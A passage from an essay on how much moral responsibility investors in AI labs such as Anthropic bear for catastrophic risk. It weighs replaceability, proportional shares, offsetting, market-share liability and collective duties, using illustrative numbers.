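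The result is just as sensitive to the added risk per dollar. If $100 billion raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, all the figures fall by a factor of 100, so the 40 deaths become 0.4. An investor who disagrees with the estimate should say which input is wrong. Someone who thinks the money is easy to replace and someone who thinks AI is safe can both arrive at a low number, but different evidence would change their minds.

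### How the proportional share compares

The 800 deaths at a pass-through of one match the proportional share of a $10 million investment in the earlier example of a $65 billion round. The size of the round makes no difference to that share. If the lab had raised twice as much, the investor's fraction would be half as large and the total harm twice as large. In general, when every dollar adds the same risk:

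Expected difference = pass-through × proportional share

The pass-through is the only numerical difference between the two replies to the replaceability claim. With a pass-through of 0.2, an investor who accepts the share-of-the-total view counts five times as many deaths as one who looks only at the expected difference. With a pass-through of 0.05, the investor counts 20 times as many. If an early lead investor has a pass-through of 1.23, the expected difference is larger than the share of the total, at 984 deaths for every $10 million.

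The investor's fair share equals the expected difference if investors bear all the responsibility for the harm, in proportion to their money. If the lab's founders and staff bear half of it, the investor's share falls to 400 deaths, but the expected difference doesn't change. The Shapley value would generally give a different share.

The proportional share also matches the expected number of lives saved by withdrawing only if risk rises in proportion to funding. Suppose a lab spends its first money on the most dangerous work, so that the last dollars add half as much risk as the average dollar. The proportional share is based on the average, so it is still 800 deaths. But withdrawing $10 million would save only 400 expected lives with a pass-through of one, and 80 with a pass-through of 0.2. If the last dollars instead paid for the most dangerous model, the proportional share would be lower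 than the expected number of lives saved at a pass-through of one.

### If the money might make things safer

All of these calculations assume that more money for the lab raises the risk. An investor who faces sign uncertainty has to average over both possibilities:

Expected added risk = (probability that money raises risk × size of the rise) − (probability that it lowers risk × size of the fall)

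Take an investor who thinks there is a 60% chance that $100 billion raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a 40% chance that it lowers it by the same amount. The average is a rise of 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the earlier assumption. Both the share and the expected difference fall to a fifth:

| Chance that the money raises the risk | Proportional share of $10 million | Expected difference at 0.2 | Expected difference at 0.05 |
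|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 deaths | 160 deaths | 40 deaths |
| 60% | 160 deaths | 32 deaths | 8 deaths |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 160 lives saved | 32 lives saved | 8 lives saved |

Neither reply shows whether an investment does good or harm. Investors share credit for a benefit in the same way they share blame for a harm, and pass-through shrinks both equally. An investor who believes that Anthropic makes the world safer, but that others would have replaced 95% of the money, can claim only 5% of the benefit they could claim if no one would have replaced it.

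An investor who is fairly confident that the lab does good may still cause harm in expectation, because the possible harm can be larger than the possible benefit. If $100 billion has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 10% chance of raising it by 0.2 percentage points, it raises the risk by 0.011 percentage points on average. A $10 million investment's share of that increase is 88 expected deaths.

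People who discussed Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI disagreed in this way. One imagined that the grant had made the race to build AI 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which seemed to them an amazingly good trade. Someone replied that the speed-up was probably much larger. Another commenter liked the argument, but their instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good, and they were unsure enough that a decent counterargument could change their mind. Knowing that nobody else would have given the $30 million wouldn't have helped them agree.

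Later events didn't make the answer obvious. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The next day, the participant who had praised the grant still thought it looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman might start a less careful lab, or return and remove the directors most concerned with safety. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

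The direction of the effect also depends on what displaced investors do with their money. Tallinn hoped to keep out investors who didn't care about safety, but those investors still have money to spend. Suppose that $10 million goes to a lab that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points per $100 billion, and that pass-through is 0.2. The lab gets $2 million more, which saves 160 expected lives. Other investors are left with $8 million that they would otherwise have put into the same lab. If they put half of it into rival labs that raise the risk at the same rate, and pass-through there is also 0.2, the rivals get $800,000 more, which causes 64 expected deaths. The net benefit is 96 expected lives saved instead of 160. If the rivals raised the risk three times as much per dollar, the investment in the safer lab would cause 32 more expected deaths than it prevented.

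## What an investor who bears a share of the risk would owe

Suppose an investor buys $10 million of new shares in an oversubscribed offering, and other buyers would have replaced every dollar. On the earlier figures, the purchase makes an expected difference of zero deaths, and the investor's proportional share is 800 expected deaths. Someone who looks only at the difference will conclude that the investor owes nothing, but anyone who divides up the total has to explain what being assigned 800 expected deaths obliges the investor to do.

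People can owe something for a loss they did nothing to increase. If a friend gives you a painting and you learn that he stole it, you have to return it, even if he would otherwise have given it to somebody else. But you owe the painting because you have it, and its value sets the size of the debt. By the same reasoning, the investor might owe the profit on the shares, which could be far more or far less than a share of the harm. Unlike the painting, the profit also has no clear recipient, because the risk from AI falls on everyone and may never turn into harm.

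### Before the harm and after it

Before a catastrophe, an investor may have a duty not to add to the risk, or to help reduce it. Afterward, the investor may have a duty to compensate the victims. Extinction would make the second duty meaningless because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so any obligation an investor has for that risk has to be met beforehand.

Paying people in advance for the danger would cost far more than the $10 million investment. When American regulators weigh the cost of a safety rule, they value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million a death, the 40 expected deaths from an ordinary purchase with a pass-through of 0.05 come to $400 million, and a share of 800 deaths comes to $8 billion. The estimate of deaths rests on invented inputs, but it would have to be 40 times too high for even the smaller amount to fall to $10 million.

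In a lesser disaster, such as criminals using an AI model to shut down a country's power grid, most of the victims would survive and could receive money. But the law limits shareholders' losses to what they paid for their shares. For a $10 million stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion, a proportional share of $100 billion in damage is about $667,000. If the damage were $10 trillion, the share would be about $67 million, most of which the investor would never have to pay.

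### Staying out

Before any harm occurs, the investor's most obvious duty is to refrain from investing. If expected difference matters, the strength of this duty depends on pass-through. If the investor's share of the risk matters instead, the duty is equally strong however many other buyers are waiting.

In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) looks for a rule that people could reasonably accept for harms like gentrification, where many uncoordinated acts do damage that nobody intended. A ban on every act that sometimes adds up to such a harm would be effective, but it would restrict people's freedom too much, since no affluent person could ever move to a poor neighborhood. Kahn prefers a rule based on Nefsky's conditions for helping, under which people should hold back when the harm is a real danger but enough restraint could still help prevent it.

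Parfit's principle is less demanding, because it requires restraint only from the smallest group that could prevent the harm. Kahn tests it with a case in which 20 people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release chemical B and 40 release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three produces a gas that kills six people. The smallest group that could prevent this is the 20 who release A, so only they have to stop. Kahn thinks this is unfair to them, since the others are in much the same position. The requirement also fails to prevent the deaths if even one of the 20 disobeys, because the gas still forms.

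Some invented numbers show how much the fragility matters. If each person independently has a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 do is about 36%. If the rule applies to all 90 people, only one of the three groups needs to obey completely, and the chance that at least one does is about 56%.

An AI lab also needs several inputs, including researchers, chips and capital. If it depended on fewer chip suppliers than investors, Parfit's principle might require restraint only from the suppliers. Kahn's rule would apply to the investors too, though it excuses people whose restraint can't help, such as an investor whom others are certain to replace. But those others fall under the same rule, so the investor can claim the exemption only by predicting that they will ignore the rule.

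### Investing and giving the returns away

Jaan Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This resembles carbon offsetting, which John Broome has defended as a way for people who emit carbon to avoid harming anyone. The comparison helps Tallinn in one respect, because if the safety work lowers the probability of extinction by as much as the investment raised it, it benefits the same people the investment endangered, and nobody is left worse off to make someone else safer.

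The cost of a full offset depends on which reply is right. Suppose that a dollar of safety work lowers the risk exactly as much as an extra dollar for the lab raises it. Offsetting 40 expected deaths then costs $500,000, while offsetting a share of 800 costs $10 million, as much as the investment itself:

| Effect of a safety dollar, compared with a lab dollar | Cost of offsetting 40 deaths | Cost of offsetting 800 deaths |
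|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as large | $5 million | $100 million |
| Equal | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Ten times as large | $50,000 | $1 million |

Nobody knows which row is correct. Replacement also affects gifts. If other donors would have paid for half of the safety research that a gift funds, the gift achieves only half as much as it seems to. An investor who says that others would have funded the lab also has to ask whether others would have funded the safety work.

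An early backer may be able to afford a very large offset. In the earlier example, the backer's $10 million became 0.5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a stake of $7.5 billion. If the whole company adds 3 million expected deaths, the backer's share under the banks' rule is 15,000. Offsetting those deaths would cost about $188 million, or 2.5% of the stake, if safety dollars and lab dollars have equal and opposite effects.

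That calculation assumes that the backer can sell the shares in time. In the 2025 discussion of his investments, Tallinn conceded that he often can't. He called illiquidity a big constraint on his giving and said that his policy doesn't work too well if powerful AI arrives very soon. He had also argued that his giving depends on his wealth, and that the world needs that giving more if AI progresses faster. A stake in a lab should grow in value when AI advances quickly, but fast progress also leaves less time to sell the stake, choose projects and finish the research.

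Anthropic's listing in November 2026 eased the problem but did not remove it. Early shareholders in a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before they can sell, and the price can fall in the meantime. According to The Week's *Anthropic* (2026), the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion after it listed, but its shares fell below the offer price within days. A backer could help sooner by borrowing against the stake or giving away other money first.

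One of Tallinn's critics asked whether the safety work he had supported made up for the extra competition his investments encouraged. Tallinn agreed that this was a real question and said his grant program repeatedly faces uncertainty about whether a project does good or harm. The critic counted $16 million in grants in 2022 and $41 million in 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the channels for Tallinn's giving. Tallinn said those figures left out about half of his philanthropy. The sums show that he was giving money before the listing, but not that the gifts offset the harm, because nobody has measured either effect.

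### Asking Anthropic to wait

An investor can also press a lab to slow down, or press governments to require it to. In October 2026, Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to Dario Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its public offering. He wanted the company to address concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development first, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) notes that Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown. 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026) reports that Levine argued the caution Amodei wanted in developing AI should also apply to the timing of the offering.

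Levine oversees pension funds that held $330 billion at the end of August and serve more than 750,000 people, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). The city's private-market exposure to Anthropic was under $10 million (now財經's *Anthropic IPO丨紐約市主計長促其暫停推進*), or at most about 0.003% of the funds' assets. Selling that stake to another investor would not have taken any cash from Anthropic. Levine had much more influence as a public official whose funds could have bought billions of dollars of the new shares.

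Levine's letter is an imperfect example of someone acting on a share of the responsibility, because he also warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage the share price. That is a reason to protect pensioners' savings, and an investor moved only by it would have no objection to a company whose risks fell entirely on other people.

البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reports that on November 2 Levine renewed his warning and added a complaint about weakened shareholder rights. If shareholders have little power, buying shares to influence the lab from inside is less useful, and the best time to make demands is before investing. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution before the offering.

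Anthropic went ahead with the offering. The day after Levine sent his letter, the company announced employee-level access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. But Amodei had promised outside scrutiny in September, so the timing is poor evidence that Levine caused the announcement.

A petition against the offering had even less time to work. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs 2026) reported it on November 18, the day Anthropic set its price. Critics accused the company of retreating from its promises on regulation. Investors had already placed nearly $500 billion of orders, so a petition could hardly have left the shares unsold, though it might still have influenced employees or lawmakers. Signers also didn't need to own shares. People who have never funded a lab can object to the danger it puts them in, so an investor's reason to speak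 up may not depend on sharing the blame.

Small chances count here as they do for investments. Suppose a letter has one chance in a million of bringing about a rule that lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point:

Expected lives saved = 1/1,000,000 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80

That is twice the 40 expected deaths an investor would avoid by not making the $10 million purchase, and a letter costs almost nothing. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and a bad rule could do harm. Still, someone who accepts the expected-difference reply can't treat not investing as the only duty or assume it is the most important one.

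Tallinn's critic made a more modest proposal, that an investor who thinks a startup may do more harm than good, but invests because others would anyway, could publish those concerns before the deal. Engineers considering a job there could then judge for themselves, and the executives would be easier to hold to account. This would partly answer Wei Dai's worry that an investment looks like an endorsement, and it doesn't depend on selling any shares.

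### Stock set aside for the damage

A Chinese-language column, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026), reports that Anthropic itself announced a plan on October 18 to put 5% of its stock into a charitable fund, subject to shareholder approval. At May's valuation of $965 billion, that stock would be worth about $48 billion. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50%. With pledges from founders and employees, about 20% of the company might eventually go to public purposes. One aim was to help people who lose their jobs to AI, possibly with direct payments.

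A fund like this would make shareholders contribute in proportion to what they own, much as they would under the share-of-the-total view. If the fund received new shares amounting to 5% of the enlarged company, a $10 million stake would shrink to $9.5 million. But someone who bought after the announcement could have paid a lower price to allow for this. The earlier owners would then have borne the loss, and the new buyer couldn't count it as a contribution.

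A fund that holds Anthropic stock can compensate for some harms better than others. If AI is capable enough to replace many workers, Anthropic's shares should be valuable when those workers need help. But if one of Anthropic's own models causes a disaster, the shares may collapse. A 75% fall would leave the fund with $12 billion instead of $48 billion when claims were at their highest. Paying people who have lost their jobs also does nothing to make extinction less likely. To reduce that risk, the fund would also have to pay for safety work.

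### The drug companies that paid by market share

American courts have made companies pay for a share of a harm without proof of which one caused it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, alleging that her mother's use of the drug had given her cancer. DES was a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had sold DES made from the same formula, and decades later Sindell couldn't identify the maker of the pills her mother took.

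The California Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that she didn't have to. If she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. With damages of $1 million, a company with 10% of the market would owe $100,000. The dissenters objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury.

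The rule makes more sense across many cases. If DES injured 1,000 people, a company that sold a tenth of the pills probably injured about 100 of them. Paying a tenth of the damages in all 1,000 cases costs it about as much as paying in full for those 100. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court went further and held companies liable in proportion to their share of the national market, even if they could prove they hadn't made a particular plaintiff's pills. The court wanted to match each company's liability to the risk that company had created for the public.

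Neither ruling let a company avoid liability by arguing that a rival would have sold the same pills. The analogy to replaceable investors fails in several ways, even though that reasoning would support holding them responsible. Each DES injury came from particular pills with a particular maker, and only the records were missing. When a lab pools its investors' money and trains one model, there is no fact, even an undiscovered one, about which investor's dollars harmed which victim. The DES rule's fairness also depends on averaging over many separate injuries, which is impossible for extinction because it could happen only once.

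The courts also divided the damages among the companies that made the drug, not their shareholders, so the better parallel is between drug companies and labs. If a criminal used an AI model to attack a hospital and nobody could tell which lab's model it was, a court might divide the damages by market share. That would be harder to justify than in *Sindell*, because DES pills were all alike, while one lab's models may have much better safeguards than another's.

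### When other people default

If investors share a duty to pay for safety work or to press for rules, some of them will ignore it. Suppose safety work needs $1 billion and 100 equally rich investors owe $10 million each. If 80 give nothing, the other 20 would have to give $50 million each to raise the full amount.

The philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that they don't have to cover the shares of those who refuse. He treats the duty to help others as a shared project, in which nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. On his view, each of the 20 still owes $10 million, and the $800 million shortfall is the fault of those who refused.

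Critics usually object with a case in which two adults are standing by a pond where two children are drowning. Each adult could easily save both children, but one walks away without saving either. Murphy's view seems to imply that the other adult has done enough after saving one child, which is very hard to believe. Murphy replies that leaving the second child would show appalling indifference, but he treats this as a fault in the person's character and doesn't think it shows that the duty to help has grown. The philosopher Anja Karnein argues that an adult who rescues both children may have a complaint against the one who left, but that this unfairness between the adults is no reason to let a child drown.

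The critics are more convincing when the extra burden is small and the stakes are enormous. Murphy's limit has more appeal when an investor would have to pay $50 million instead of $10 million, because that is a far greater burden than a second trip into the water. But an investor who has made billions from a lab could hardly object that $50 million is too much to pay to prevent extinction.

Murphy's limit applies to duties to help people, and a duty not to harm them works differently. If 80 of the 100 investors fund a dangerous lab, the other 20 have already stayed out completely, so they can't do more to meet that duty. They may have to do more to persuade the 80 or pay for safeguards. The 80 investors' choice to fund the lab doesn't permit the other 20 to invest either, unless it means that staying out no longer helps.

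### Responsibility as a political task

The political theorist Iris Marion Young didn't think people could settle responsibilities like these by paying individual shares. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she discusses a single mother who risks becoming homeless even though no landlord, employer or official has clearly wronged her. Young argues that everyone whose actions help sustain such a situation shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not imply blame, and people can fulfil it only by acting together.

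Young still expects more from some people than from others. What each should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together. A lead investor with a board seat has power, and an early backer has benefited greatly. A pension system such as New York's can act for hundreds of thousands of people at once. Someone with $10,000 of stock has little power alone but could join other shareholders. None of this depends on whether another buyer would have taken the shares.

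Walsh (2023), in *Collective Impact*, assigns even less responsibility to individuals. He argues that governments, regulators and those who profit from collective harms are responsible for them, because moral arguments will never persuade enough individuals to change their behavior. Even if he is right about that, the people who could be persuaded may still have a duty. His argument also doesn't excuse most investors, because they profit if the lab succeeds.

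Young's refusal to assign blame is harder to defend. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, objects that people who fail to carry out a forward-looking duty can later be blamed for that failure. If an investor ought to campaign for regulation this year and does nothing, the investor can be blamed for it next year.

Kahn agrees with Young that political organization is the best response, but argues that each person has an individual duty to help bring it about. Governments can assign different tasks to different people, spread the burden fairly, and enforce the rules so that people who comply needn't worry that their efforts are wasted. Tallinn's critic wanted this kind of duty to be confrontational. He thought that Tallinn's published priorities for restraining AI, which included a global off-switch and certifying data centers, put little pressure on companies. He suggested funding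 local coalitions already fighting new data centers. Tallinn replied that the priorities were more than a year old and badly needed an update.

Kahn adds a duty of restraint to the duty to organize when harm may arrive before organizing succeeds. This applies to an investor who thinks a catastrophe is possible within a few years. On Kahn's view, if staying out could still help, an investor who campaigns for regulation but keeps buying new shares has met only one of the two duties.
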